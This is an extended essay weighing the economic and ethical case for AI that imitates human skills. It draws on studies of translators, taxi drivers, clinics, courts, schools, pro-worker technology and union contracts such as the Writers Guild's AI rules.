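The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use "capability" in a wider sense than skill, to mean a real freedom to do or be something that a person has reason to value, such as being healthy or taking part in politics. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which also require the right circumstances. A translator whom no agency will pay keeps her internal capability but loses the combined capability of living as a translator. If machine translation lets a migrant read a letter from the tax office, the migrant gains a combined capability without learning the language.

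The capability approach counts gains as well as losses, and it looks beyond income to what people can do with it. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, one of which includes being able to work as a human being, using practical reason and enjoying mutual recognition with other workers. In her view, justice requires that every person reach a minimum level of each, and plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another.

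This is a clearer test than the price. A translator whose income falls from $80,000 to $60,000 probably has no complaint of justice. One who loses her home and health insurance does have one, and the benefit of cheaper subtitles to many viewers doesn't answer it. But her complaint is against a society that lets her fall below the minimum, and she would have the same complaint if illness had ended her career.

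### Would people do better without paid work?

The opposite view is that making human skills worthless on the market could be good for people, and even for their skills. Danaher argues that paid work is bad in several ways and likely to stay so. Bosses have power over workers, jobs are increasingly insecure, the rewards are unfair, and work takes up people's time even at home. In Gallup's worldwide survey, only 21 per cent of employees were engaged in their work in 2024. Danaher also points out that people rarely pursue excellence or serve their community outside work because their jobs leave them too little time.

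On this view, the market develops the abilities that somebody will pay for and neglects the rest. A translator with a secure income could spend three years on a poem that no publisher would have commissioned. The worry about domination also becomes an argument for this view, because people who don't need a job are best protected against a bad boss. Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, jokes that if jobs were all that mattered, people should smoke more and get fatter, since illness creates jobs.

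In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher warns that automation outside work may leave people passive and distracted. He suggests that they might do best to devote themselves to games, broadly defined to include any pursuit with freely chosen rules and goals. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which machines could do everything better than people and even leisure might lose its point. There would be little practical reason to exercise if a pill kept people fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into the brain.

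Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. People could have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals, or take on goals for one another. For example, somebody who wants her brother to sing at her wedding would not want a better singer in his place. This partly answers the objection that nobody would be needed, since friends and relatives need particular people. It helps less with the wish to be useful to strangers, which many jobs satisfy.

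The little evidence about people with more free time is not very encouraging. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before, though they were also poor and lived among people who expected a man to have a job. The American cash experiment that Altman helped to fund eased some of its recipients' poverty. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no clear overall gain in education, though younger recipients may have studied more. But the payments only supplemented recipients' income for three years and did not free them from work.

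Scripter accepts that good lives are possible without work, and that some might be better than today's. But he argues that people can't simply exchange one source of meaning for another, because what matters to them has grown out of their own history. A 55-year-old translator has spent thirty years learning to hear when a sentence sounds wrong, and her friends and her idea of herself come largely from that work. Bowls or choral singing may be excellent and still not make up for losing it. Scripter worries most about the years when many people have lost their work but most have not, because the displaced would then have neither their old role nor a society that knows how to live without work.

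Such a loss does not prove that anyone did wrong, since people can lose just as much when coal mining or a religious order ends. But it does give those who set the pace of the change a reason to slow down. A child who grows up expecting no career can build a life around other things, but a translator near the end of her career has much less time to start again.

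## What is the case that AI benefits people in general?

When a machine lowers the price of a skill, buyers save what sellers lose. Most workers earn their living from one skill and pay for many others. A translator pays for dentistry, plumbing, accountancy and television, so machines that made every kind of expertise cheaper would lower her pay for translating but save her money on each of those services.

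Lower prices alone don't make people better off on average. Imagine ten people in ten trades, each of whom earns $60,000 and spends it equally on the work of all ten. A program then halves the price of translation. If everyone buys as much translation as before, the translator loses $30,000 of income and saves $3,000 as a buyer. The other nine save $27,000 between them, which equals her net loss. The group gains only if she uses her spare time to do something else that people want, or if the lower price lets people buy translation they used to go without.

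More than half of the people in the world have no paid job. Children, pensioners and people who look after their families need expertise but don't earn a living by selling it. Many of them live on someone else's wages, so a fall in pay can still hurt them, but a pensioner whose pension now buys more help is simply better off.

When a machine copies a skill, other workers' pay can also rise. In Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the example of London's taxi drivers, who since 1865 have had to pass a test on the city's streets. Most studied for three or four years. Phones now show anyone the way for free, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. But people who can drive but don't know the streets can now do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and five years later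 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

In their model, a job has a part that only experts can do and a part that anyone can do. Suppose one expert earns $100 a day and two other people earn $40 each elsewhere. If a machine takes over the expert's part, all three can earn $84, so the expert loses $16 and the other two gain $44 each. This works only if many people lack the skill. It also assumes that workers receive everything left after paying for the machine. That assumption is generous, since Makridis and Johnston's figures imply that American workers received about 29 cents of each dollar that AI added to output.

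### How much do buyers gain?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept as extra profit only about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got most of the rest. This is good evidence against the idea that inventions mainly enrich inventors. It does not show how the other 98 per cent was divided among people, and an industry with only a few companies might keep more.

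Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated how much American users gain from AI. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers they calculated that the average user would want $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. By July the total had risen to $183 billion, according to Nguyen's update of the paper, although the value per user had fallen slightly. AI companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was only about $14 billion in 2025.

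The gains are very uneven, however. Half of the users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. Another 12 per cent refused even $500, and they account for nearly half of the average value. People who used AI often, or used it at work, valued it most.

Answers about imaginary offers can be unreliable, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. A more basic problem is that people may want a tool partly because everyone else has it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted about $59 to leave the video app TikTok for four weeks if others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everybody to leave. A student whose classmates all write with AI might also prefer that nobody used it, yet the survey would count her reluctance to give it up as a benefit.

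### Help for people who could not afford an expert

The case is strongest for people who would otherwise have had no expert help, because no expert loses a fee when AI helps them. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years' training provide much of the care. Penda Health, a network of clinics around Nairobi, added a language model to its patient records to warn clinicians of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool.

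A more rigorous trial at Penda gave a less encouraging result. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. The tool cost 4 cents a patient, and experts gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of officers who had it. But treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 per cent of their patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers could rule out a large benefit but not a small one. The officers may have got less from the tool than they could have, because they fully followed only a fifth of its most serious warnings, even though experts judged more than nine in ten of those warnings to be safe and at least mostly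 appropriate.

Many people now ask AI about their health without a clinician. Gallup found in late 2025 that a quarter of Americans had done so, and that about 14 million had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider afterwards. About three in ten recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, PBS reported. It is less clear whether they got good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but people who consulted the same models did so at most about a third of the time, no better than people who looked for help in their usual way. Those using the models often left out important details or missed the right answer when the model gave it. The models dated from 2024, and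 newer ones may ask better questions.

In law, AI has probably helped more people get to court. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that the share of American federal civil cases in which a party had no lawyer stayed near 11 per cent for decades, then rose to 16.8 per cent in 2025. Most of the rise was in simpler cases, such as consumer credit disputes, with almost none in patent cases. People without lawyers still won outright less than 1 per cent of the time. Among their cases that ended within six months, the share that settled rose only from about 20 to 23 per cent. But because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter.

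Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and to cuts in federal enforcement, which left people to bring their own cases. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate study of 2.8 million filings, found that judges were more likely to dismiss complaints that looked AI-written. The extra paperwork also takes up judges' time, which may delay other people's cases.

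JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a British survey in which about one in six people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot about it. One pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". But chatbot users were younger, more often male and more often employed than non-users, and consulted about twice as many other sources. So far, chatbots may mainly be helping people who were already good at finding help.

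The best evidence of a benefit comes from schools. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils. Some classes used an AI tutor, which mostly asked guiding questions instead of giving answers, in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, and the rest carried on as usual. The tutor moved an average pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 60th percentile, though the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to twice as large. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google was testing its own product, although it hired an outside company to set the tests. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, found a slightly larger gain after six weeks of AI tutoring in Nigeria, but on a test that combined English with digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in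 English alone was slightly smaller than the one in Sierra Leone.

How much an AI tutor helps pupils learn depends heavily on how it works. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved many more problems while they had it, then scored 17 per cent worse than other pupils in an exam without it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm.

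### Discovery, growth and leisure

In 2026 AI also began to solve problems that the best human experts had failed to solve. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, although a mathematician working on the same problem disputes the credit. In November, according to The Quantum Insider, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove a long-standing conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Few people will notice either result in their own lives, and it may matter more that AI now does routine expert calculation cheaply. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics for less than $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about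 a day.

Discoveries made with AI can reach people through new medicines. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug that acts on it. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. The trial was small, and most drugs that look promising at this stage fail.

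Dario Amodei argues in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He accepts that experiments, clinical trials and laws would still take time. For poor countries, his "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year, which would raise output per person from $1,000 to about $6,200 in ten years, compared with about $1,480 at 4 per cent. Of the benefits optimists predict, this growth would do the most good, but it also depends most on governments, roads and power supplies that AI companies do not control.

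In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman predicts that once AI produces most basic goods and services, people will spend more time with those they love, on art and nature, or on helping others. The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast in 1930, that within a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and work about fifteen hours a week. Rich countries have reached that income, which makes more leisure possible, but people there still work far longer than fifteen hours, partly because they wanted more goods and partly because those who own little have to keep working.

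### Gains that could pay for the losses

Brynjolfsson, who warns of the Turing trap, accepts that human-like AI could bring "unprecedented wealth" and more leisure, and adds that machines often take over dangerous, dull or dirty work first. But he argues that no economic law guarantees that everyone will share in the gains.

Suppose a translation program lowers a translator's annual income from $60,000 to $40,000 and is worth $30 a year to each of 1,000 viewers. The viewers could make up her $20,000 loss by giving her $20 each, and each would still be $10 better off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way. If the viewers do pay her, the change is also a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people are better off and nobody is worse off. The program passes Kaldor and Hicks's test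 even if they pay her nothing and she remains $20,000 poorer.

People who lose pay because of AI also benefit from it as consumers, but usually too little to make up for a large loss. The typical American user gains about $137 a year from AI, and the average user about $1,500. Azar and colleagues found a relative fall in pay in jobs highly exposed to AI that comes to about $4,000 a year for an office worker on $40 an hour.

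Governments could make up the difference, but they have often failed to. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that when Chinese imports cut earnings in parts of the United States, extra government payments replaced only about a tenth of the loss. Altman estimated that his proposed tax on companies and land could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. That would more than cover the office worker's $4,000, but not a whole lost salary. No government has adopted the tax.

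Whether the viewers need to pay the translator depends on one's theory of justice. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being and care about compensation only if it adds to the total. They can't just add up dollars, because $30 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in income does everybody equal good. If each viewer earns $50,000, $30 is a rise of 0.06 per cent, and 1,000 viewers together gain as much as 60 people who each get a 1 per cent rise. The translator would need about 41 successive 1 per cent rises to get back to $60,000, so the program does more good than harm. If the viewers earn $100,000 each, their gain equals only 30 such rises, and the program does more harm than good unless they compensate her. By this reasoning, a free tutor for children in Sierra Leone is very easy to justify, while cheaper documents for wealthy clients may not be.

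Rawls held that inequalities must benefit the worst off, but he applied this principle to institutions such as property law and taxation, not to single inventions. A Rawlsian would therefore ask which set of rules for AI leaves the worst-off people in the best position. A translator on $40,000 is not among the worst off, but a migrant who can now read official letters with AI may be, so a Rawlsian can accept the translator's loss. But giving the poorest people a free chatbot would not be enough if a different tax system could give them both the chatbot and a decent income.

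A rule that nobody may impose a loss on people without their consent would give every loser a veto, and London's taxi drivers could have forbidden phone maps. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick required consent only where somebody's rights are at stake. Nobody has a right to keep a customer, so on his view the viewers owe the translator nothing. T. M. Scanlon asks instead which rules nobody could reasonably reject. The translator could reasonably reject a rule that makes her bear the whole loss when $20 from each viewer would cover it. She could not so easily reject the program itself, because deaf viewers who have never had subtitles would have a stronger complaint against a ban. Scanlon's view seems the most plausible, and it supports the machines only if the losers are actually compensated.

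### Do the benefits need machines that imitate people?

Some of the most useful AI doesn't imitate people. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, which no biologist can do by reasoning alone. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from about forty years of weather records and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Neither system could pass for a person in conversation or take over a person's whole job. But AlphaFold learned from some 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades, so AI that doesn't imitate people may still depend on a great deal of their work.

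If every benefit came from systems like these, society could have them all without emulating human intelligence. But Brynjolfsson concedes that narrow systems often improve quickly at one task and then fail when something unexpected happens, which human-like intelligence handles better. General systems have also caught up quickly with specialised ones, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems earned a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later a more general version of Google's Gemini read the problems in English and earned a gold medal within the contest's four and a half hours. General models also produced the physics answers that cost less than $3 each.

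Emulating human intelligence seems more necessary for helping people who cannot afford a professional than for advancing science, because an AI legal assistant is useful to a tenant only if it can do part of a lawyer's work. It's hard to limit that ability to people who could never have paid a lawyer, since the same program can draft a complaint for a law firm that would otherwise have hired a junior. So widening access to professional work probably also cheapens some of it.

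How much AI cheapens labour may still vary a lot. The Sierra Leonean teachers planned the lessons, paired up the pupils and led the discussions, and Google and Fab AI call the teachers' contribution essential. The pupils needed a tutor that asked good questions, but it didn't have to pass for a person or run the class alone. This suggests that benefits to users can justify building machines with many human abilities without justifying the further aim of building machines that do everything people do.

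### Does imitating the mind explain it?

A different defence is that building a mind helps us understand our own. Brynjolfsson accepts this too, and calls it perhaps the most profound benefit of human-like AI. It would count as a benefit to people in general, since anyone can learn from a scientific discovery.

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues reject much of this claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that a system can match people's behaviour without working as people do, so a match does not explain the behaviour. A calculator and a schoolgirl may both get 15 for 52 minus 37, but taking the calculator apart won't show how the girl borrows a ten. Van Rooij and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data would take an impossible amount of computing. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist,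 replied that the proof assumes nothing about patterns in people's behaviour, which may make it much easier to learn. Their argument about explanation does not depend on the proof.

The language model Centaur shows why the objection matters. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained it on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than nearly all of the specialised theories the researchers compared it with. When the psychologist John Bowers and his colleagues tried it on their own tasks, it could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Centaur may still be useful for planning experiments, but psychologists would learn very little from it about why people forget digits.

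A program that imitates people can explain something about them if it contains a definite idea of how they think. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published a program that reproduced children's wrong answers in subtraction. A child who says that 52 minus 37 is 25 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A program that follows this rule predicts her next mistake, and a teacher can check the prediction and correct the rule. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues also want to keep AI for this kind of work, using it to state theories precisely enough to test them.

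Commercial developers have little reason to build programs that reproduce human mistakes, because customers want correct answers. Researchers can still study commercial models and may find ideas about learning or language worth testing on people. But the computers psychologists need for this cost very little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on data centres. Wanting to understand the mind is a good reason to emulate some of its abilities on a small scale, but a weak reason to try to automate most paid work.

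## Does the fault lie in imitating people, or in who controls the machines?

People who object to automating most paid work disagree about what has gone wrong. Some blame the goal of matching human abilities and want developers to build different machines. Others think almost any machine will cheapen labour as long as employers hold most of the power, so they want workers to bargain collectively or own a share of the machines.

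### Machines that make human skill worth more

Acemoglu and colleagues blame the goal. They call a technology *pro-worker* if it makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do, and they sort technologies into five types:

| Type | What it does | Example | Value of existing expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes people faster at their present tasks | An electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | May rise or fall | Unclear |
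| Capital-augmenting | Improves a machine people already use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automating | Takes over a task | A robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert people do an expert's task | A sensor that reads blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Unclear |
| Task-creating | Creates work that needs new know-how | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Yes |

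A faster tool doesn't guarantee higher pay, because it can push down the price of the work. Suppose an electrician wires two rooms a day at $150 each and earns $300. With a better tool she wires three, but so do her competitors, and if the price falls to $90 a room she earns $270. Fibre-optic cabling was different because people had to learn how to plan, install and maintain it, and at first few could.

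Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the choice with aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, typically earning $79,000, and they need federal certification or a certified supervisor. An airline might buy any of three imaginary AI tools:

- The Automator watches through a camera on a hard hat and tells "any kid with a screwdriver" what to do. Airlines would have no reason to go on paying for a certified mechanic's knowledge.
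- The Assistant studies photographs and diagnostic data, suggests tests and fills in the paperwork. A trained mechanic can then take on harder repairs, although novices can also do more of what only veterans used to do.
- Liftoff uses simulations to teach aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anybody does this work yet, so nobody faces new competition.

The same language model could probably run all three, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that pro-worker AI is not a distinct kind of technology. They compare two real products. Empowerment Companion advises cleaners, many of them disabled, on how to do each task, and uses a camera to confirm that they have done it. Amazon manages its Flex delivery drivers through an app that hires, monitors and dismisses them. They guess that the technology differs little, and that the difference is what the companies want from it.

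Another of their examples suggests that the fault is not in imitating people. Food couriers in China often have to telephone customers to get into a building, which put deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers at a disadvantage. In 2024 one delivery platform added software that converts between speech and text. These couriers' customer reviews had been worse than other couriers' and became just as good, and their overall performance became better than other couriers', probably because many of them had more experience. The software imitates two human abilities, hearing and talking, and it made the couriers' other skills worth more. A company could use the same software to replace people who answer telephones.

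### Why companies might choose the wrong tools

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why companies would need encouragement to make pro-worker tools, even if the tools are useful. Managers may prefer a machine that weakens a union, or one that replaces workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, even if it adds little to output. Large AI companies already know how to sell automation to businesses, and start-ups build what the large AI companies might buy. The AI field also treats AGI as its highest goal.

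The evidence for the first explanation is good, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation did fall on well-paid jobs of this kind. There is much less evidence for the claim about AI developers. Acemoglu and colleagues say that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes to automation, and that they rely on anecdotes. Some of the most successful AI products so far have been coding assistants, which have made many experienced programmers more productive.

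They propose nine policies. Governments would steer AI in health care and education, hire their own AI experts, fund research on how people and AI work together, and offer prizes for good tools. They would also tax labour and machinery equally, enforce competition law, give workers a voice, stop workers' expertise from being copied without compensation, and loosen licensing rules, such as those that stop nurses from doing work reserved for doctors.

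Public purchasing is probably the strongest of these. Government insurance paid 43 per cent of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, so officials don't have to prove that the market has failed before deciding what to buy. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic records, the share using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. But that shows only that public money can spread a technology, and many doctors complain that the records have given them more typing.

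### One worker's automation, another's opening

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu want researchers to stop treating human performance as the benchmark. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb disagree in a Brookings paper, arguing that the benchmark matters less than whose task the machine takes over. Much of AI copies skills that a fairly small number of well-paid people have, which lets many others do their work. Phone maps, for example, copied the knowledge of London taxi drivers. Engineers who set out to replace somebody may therefore end up helping most workers. A tool that augments only highly paid professionals can widen the gap between them and everyone else.

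The result depends on two conditions. First, many people outside the trade must be able to do the rest of the job. If every worker already has the skill, automating it lets nobody new in, and wages can fall even in the paper's model. Second, the machine must leave something for people to do. A phone that gives directions still leaves the driving, which is why so many people could work for Uber. Self-driving taxis, which now operate in several American cities, handle both the directions and the driving. The argument is therefore a good defence of machines that do part of a job, but not of AGI.

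Gans raised a sharper objection in a 2026 online reply to Acemoglu and colleagues. He points out that education also levels expertise, and that universal schooling ended the large advantage literate people had when few others could read and write, yet few people think schools are bad for workers. He also sees a paradox in the definition, because expertise pays well only while it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to make it less valuable.

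Acemoglu and colleagues can answer the paradox by saying that demand for a skill can grow faster than the number of people who learn it, as happened with data scientists. The job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, typically earning $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues can also say that they call levelling technologies a mixed blessing, not a harm. But if schools are only a mixed blessing too, and are still obviously worth paying for, then a government can't decide whether to pay for a tool by asking whether it is pro-worker.

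Gans also complains that few of the nine policies follow from any identified market failure. Economists justify taxing pollution by pointing to a cost that polluters don't pay, and he thinks a case for steering AI needs something similar. This criticism is fair for several items on the list, such as hiring experts, which would be sensible whatever AI did to wages. It is less fair for equal taxation, because a tax code that favours machines over people is the kind of bias he wants identified.

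### Does unreliable AI help more than it replaces?

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at assisting experts than at replacing them, because it makes mistakes. They argue that nobody would put up with a spreadsheet that invented numbers, but that a stethoscope is useful to a doctor even though it is fallible.

A client can save money with an imperfect machine, as long as the machine, the checking and the corrections together cost less than the person. Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for a report. An agent attempts it for $10, checking the result costs $15, and the client pays the freelancer the full $100 whenever the attempt fails. The client saves money if the agent succeeds more than a quarter of the time. If it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the average report costs $85 and freelancers get 40 per cent less work. If checking cost $70, the agent would have to succeed more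 than 80 per cent of the time.

Acemoglu and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, when agents could do very few of the paid projects in the Remote Labor Index. By November the best agent could do 41.3 per cent of them. That is enough to replace a good deal of freelance work where clients can easily tell a good result from a bad one.

Their claim has held up better for whole jobs. None of the six models in Epoch AI's late 2026 test met the standard expected of an employee. People also still have to check the work, and where a hidden mistake could kill somebody, as in aircraft repair, certified workers are likely to stay for some time.

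The idea that people and AI naturally work well together is doubtful too. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatoq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the machine and to worsen them when the machine was better. So the case for using AI as an assistant weakens as AI becomes better than the people it assists. Nor does using AI this way protect everyone's job, since one editor may end up checking AI-written reports that four colleagues used to write.

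### The case against blaming technology

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with close ties to unions, blames unequal power in the labour market instead. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that political decisions undercut American workers after 1979, as governments let the minimum wage lose value, failed to protect the right to organise unions, and tolerated high unemployment. They say that blaming technology excuses the people behind those decisions.

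They measure technological progress by productivity, the income an average hour of work generates. Since the Second World War, periods of faster productivity growth have had lower unemployment. Their best example is the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity was growing quickly, but unemployment was so low that even workers who usually did badly got real raises. Employment of Americans who finished high school but not college has dropped a great deal since 2000, while it has held up or risen in other rich countries that adopted the same computers.

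Bivens and Zipperer's most concrete example is the black box in long-distance lorries. Companies first installed it to check that drivers rested as the law required, but manufacturers now sell it partly as a way to pay drivers only for the time they spend moving freight. In 2021 and 2022, drivers often waited unpaid for hours or even days at congested American ports, though the same box could have proved that they were waiting. Bivens and Zipperer conclude that drivers went unpaid because they had lost the strong unions of the 1950s, not because nobody could measure their time.

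The black box also shows how technology can shift power. An employer can get people to work hard either by watching them closely or by paying them enough that they fear losing the job. When watching becomes cheaper, the employer has less reason to pay well. Bivens and Zipperer describe this mechanism and add that it can lower productivity, since managers spend more time supervising. This undermines their use of slow productivity growth as a sign that technology has done workers little harm, since some machines may mainly move money from workers to owners. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation explains about half the growth in American wage inequality since 1980 also suggests that the harm has not been small. The international comparison shows that institutions can protect workers from such harm, but it doesn't show that technology posed no threat to them.

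On the left, the labour historian Resnikoff goes further, arguing in *Contesting the Idea of Progress* that AI is mostly a story employers tell while they break good jobs into worse ones. Offices that bought computers after the 1950s hired more clerical workers, but gave many of them the monotonous task of punching cards. Amazon admitted that workers in India had watched video of shoppers to draw up the bills in its supposedly automatic shops. Resnikoff blames the relationship between capital and labour, and he wants unions to be able to refuse a machine without feeling that they are blocking progress.

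He is right that companies have passed off cheap labour as AI, but that doesn't describe most AI in 2026. Agents now produce programs and drawings without hidden workers making them. A union that believed AI was mainly a story told by companies might bargain badly, because it would underestimate what the employer could do without its members.

### How much can bargaining power do?

The wage bargain between the translator and the agency shows how the two diagnoses fit together. Together they produced work worth 100, she could earn 40 elsewhere, and they split the gain from agreeing equally. Suppose she now joins a union strong enough to win her three-quarters of that gain.

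| Cost of the machine | Wage with an equal split | Wage with a strong union | Gain from the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| 70 | 55 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The union helps her as long as the machine costs more than she could earn elsewhere. After that, there is no surplus left to share. So Bivens and Zipperer are right that the same machine does less harm where workers have bargaining power, but a good enough machine can make that power useless, as critics of automation argue.

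A union can still win a rule against using the machine, which takes away the agency's fallback and restores the wage in the table's first row. It can also press for policies that raise what the translator would have without the job, such as more generous unemployment insurance. These policies help her even if the agency replaces her.

Brynjolfsson worries that people whose labour nobody needs cannot insist on a share of the wealth. This worry applies to some of the Economic Policy Institute's remedies but not others. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Low unemployment raised pay between 2021 and 2023, when young Americans without degrees got large raises by changing jobs, but it does so only if firms that want to produce more have to hire people. Public insurance depends on votes, so it could survive even if workers were no longer needed, as long as elections still decide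 who gets what.

### What union contracts have achieved

The best-known contract on AI is the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, under which nothing AI writes counts as literary material, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a new script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without this rule, it could generate a script and pay a writer $40,000 to repair it. With the rule, a writer who starts from an AI draft gets the full $100,000, so the studio saves nothing on the fee. The subtitlers had no such protection when agencies cut their pay for correcting a machine's draft. Studios also cannot require a writer to use AI, and they must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer, as the Writers Guild of America West's *Know Your Rights* explains.

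The contract addresses the claim that machines cheapen labour, and the evidence that it works is fairly good. The Writers Guild of America East announced in April 2026 that the studios had agreed to keep the rules until May 2030 and that members had ratified the new contract by 4,282 votes to 456. But although the rules set a price for writing, they do not require studios to order any. The Writers Guild of America West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) attributes part of the strain on the writers' health fund to a shrinking industry with fewer jobs. According to Resnikoff, the Guild first wanted to keep language models out altogether but settled for protecting credits and pay.

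Two advantages made the Guild's rules possible. Its contract covers the major studios together, so none of them can undercut the others by using AI more cheaply, and its members could stop production for nearly five months. Freelance translators have neither advantage, and in the United States self-employed people who agree on their rates may break competition law. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes bargaining across whole sectors, with boards that set standards for an industry. This would address undercutting within a country, although an agency could still send the work abroad.

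Most union members have much weaker protection. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, reports a survey of 1,634 of them in early 2025. About 38 per cent said their contract had at least one clause on software that monitors or manages workers, most often a requirement to notify them. Nearly half did not know enough about their contract to say. Since about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, the clauses cover about 4 per cent of the workforce. The sectors where these clauses are most common are also not the ones where workers report the most monitoring.

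Members with more such clauses said they had more influence over technology at work. Each extra clause, up to a maximum of six, was associated with a rating about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale, after adjusting for sector, union and personal characteristics, according to the appendix that the Washington Center for Equitable Growth published with the survey. The clauses may have given members that influence, or members who take an interest in their union may know more about both the clauses and the influence they have. The survey offers some evidence about domination at work but none about the cheapening of labour, because it did not measure pay.

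The Center for American Progress reports that other American unions have negotiated against job cuts and for a share of productivity gains. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders call for the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union. The House passed the bill in 2021, but the Senate has not passed it.

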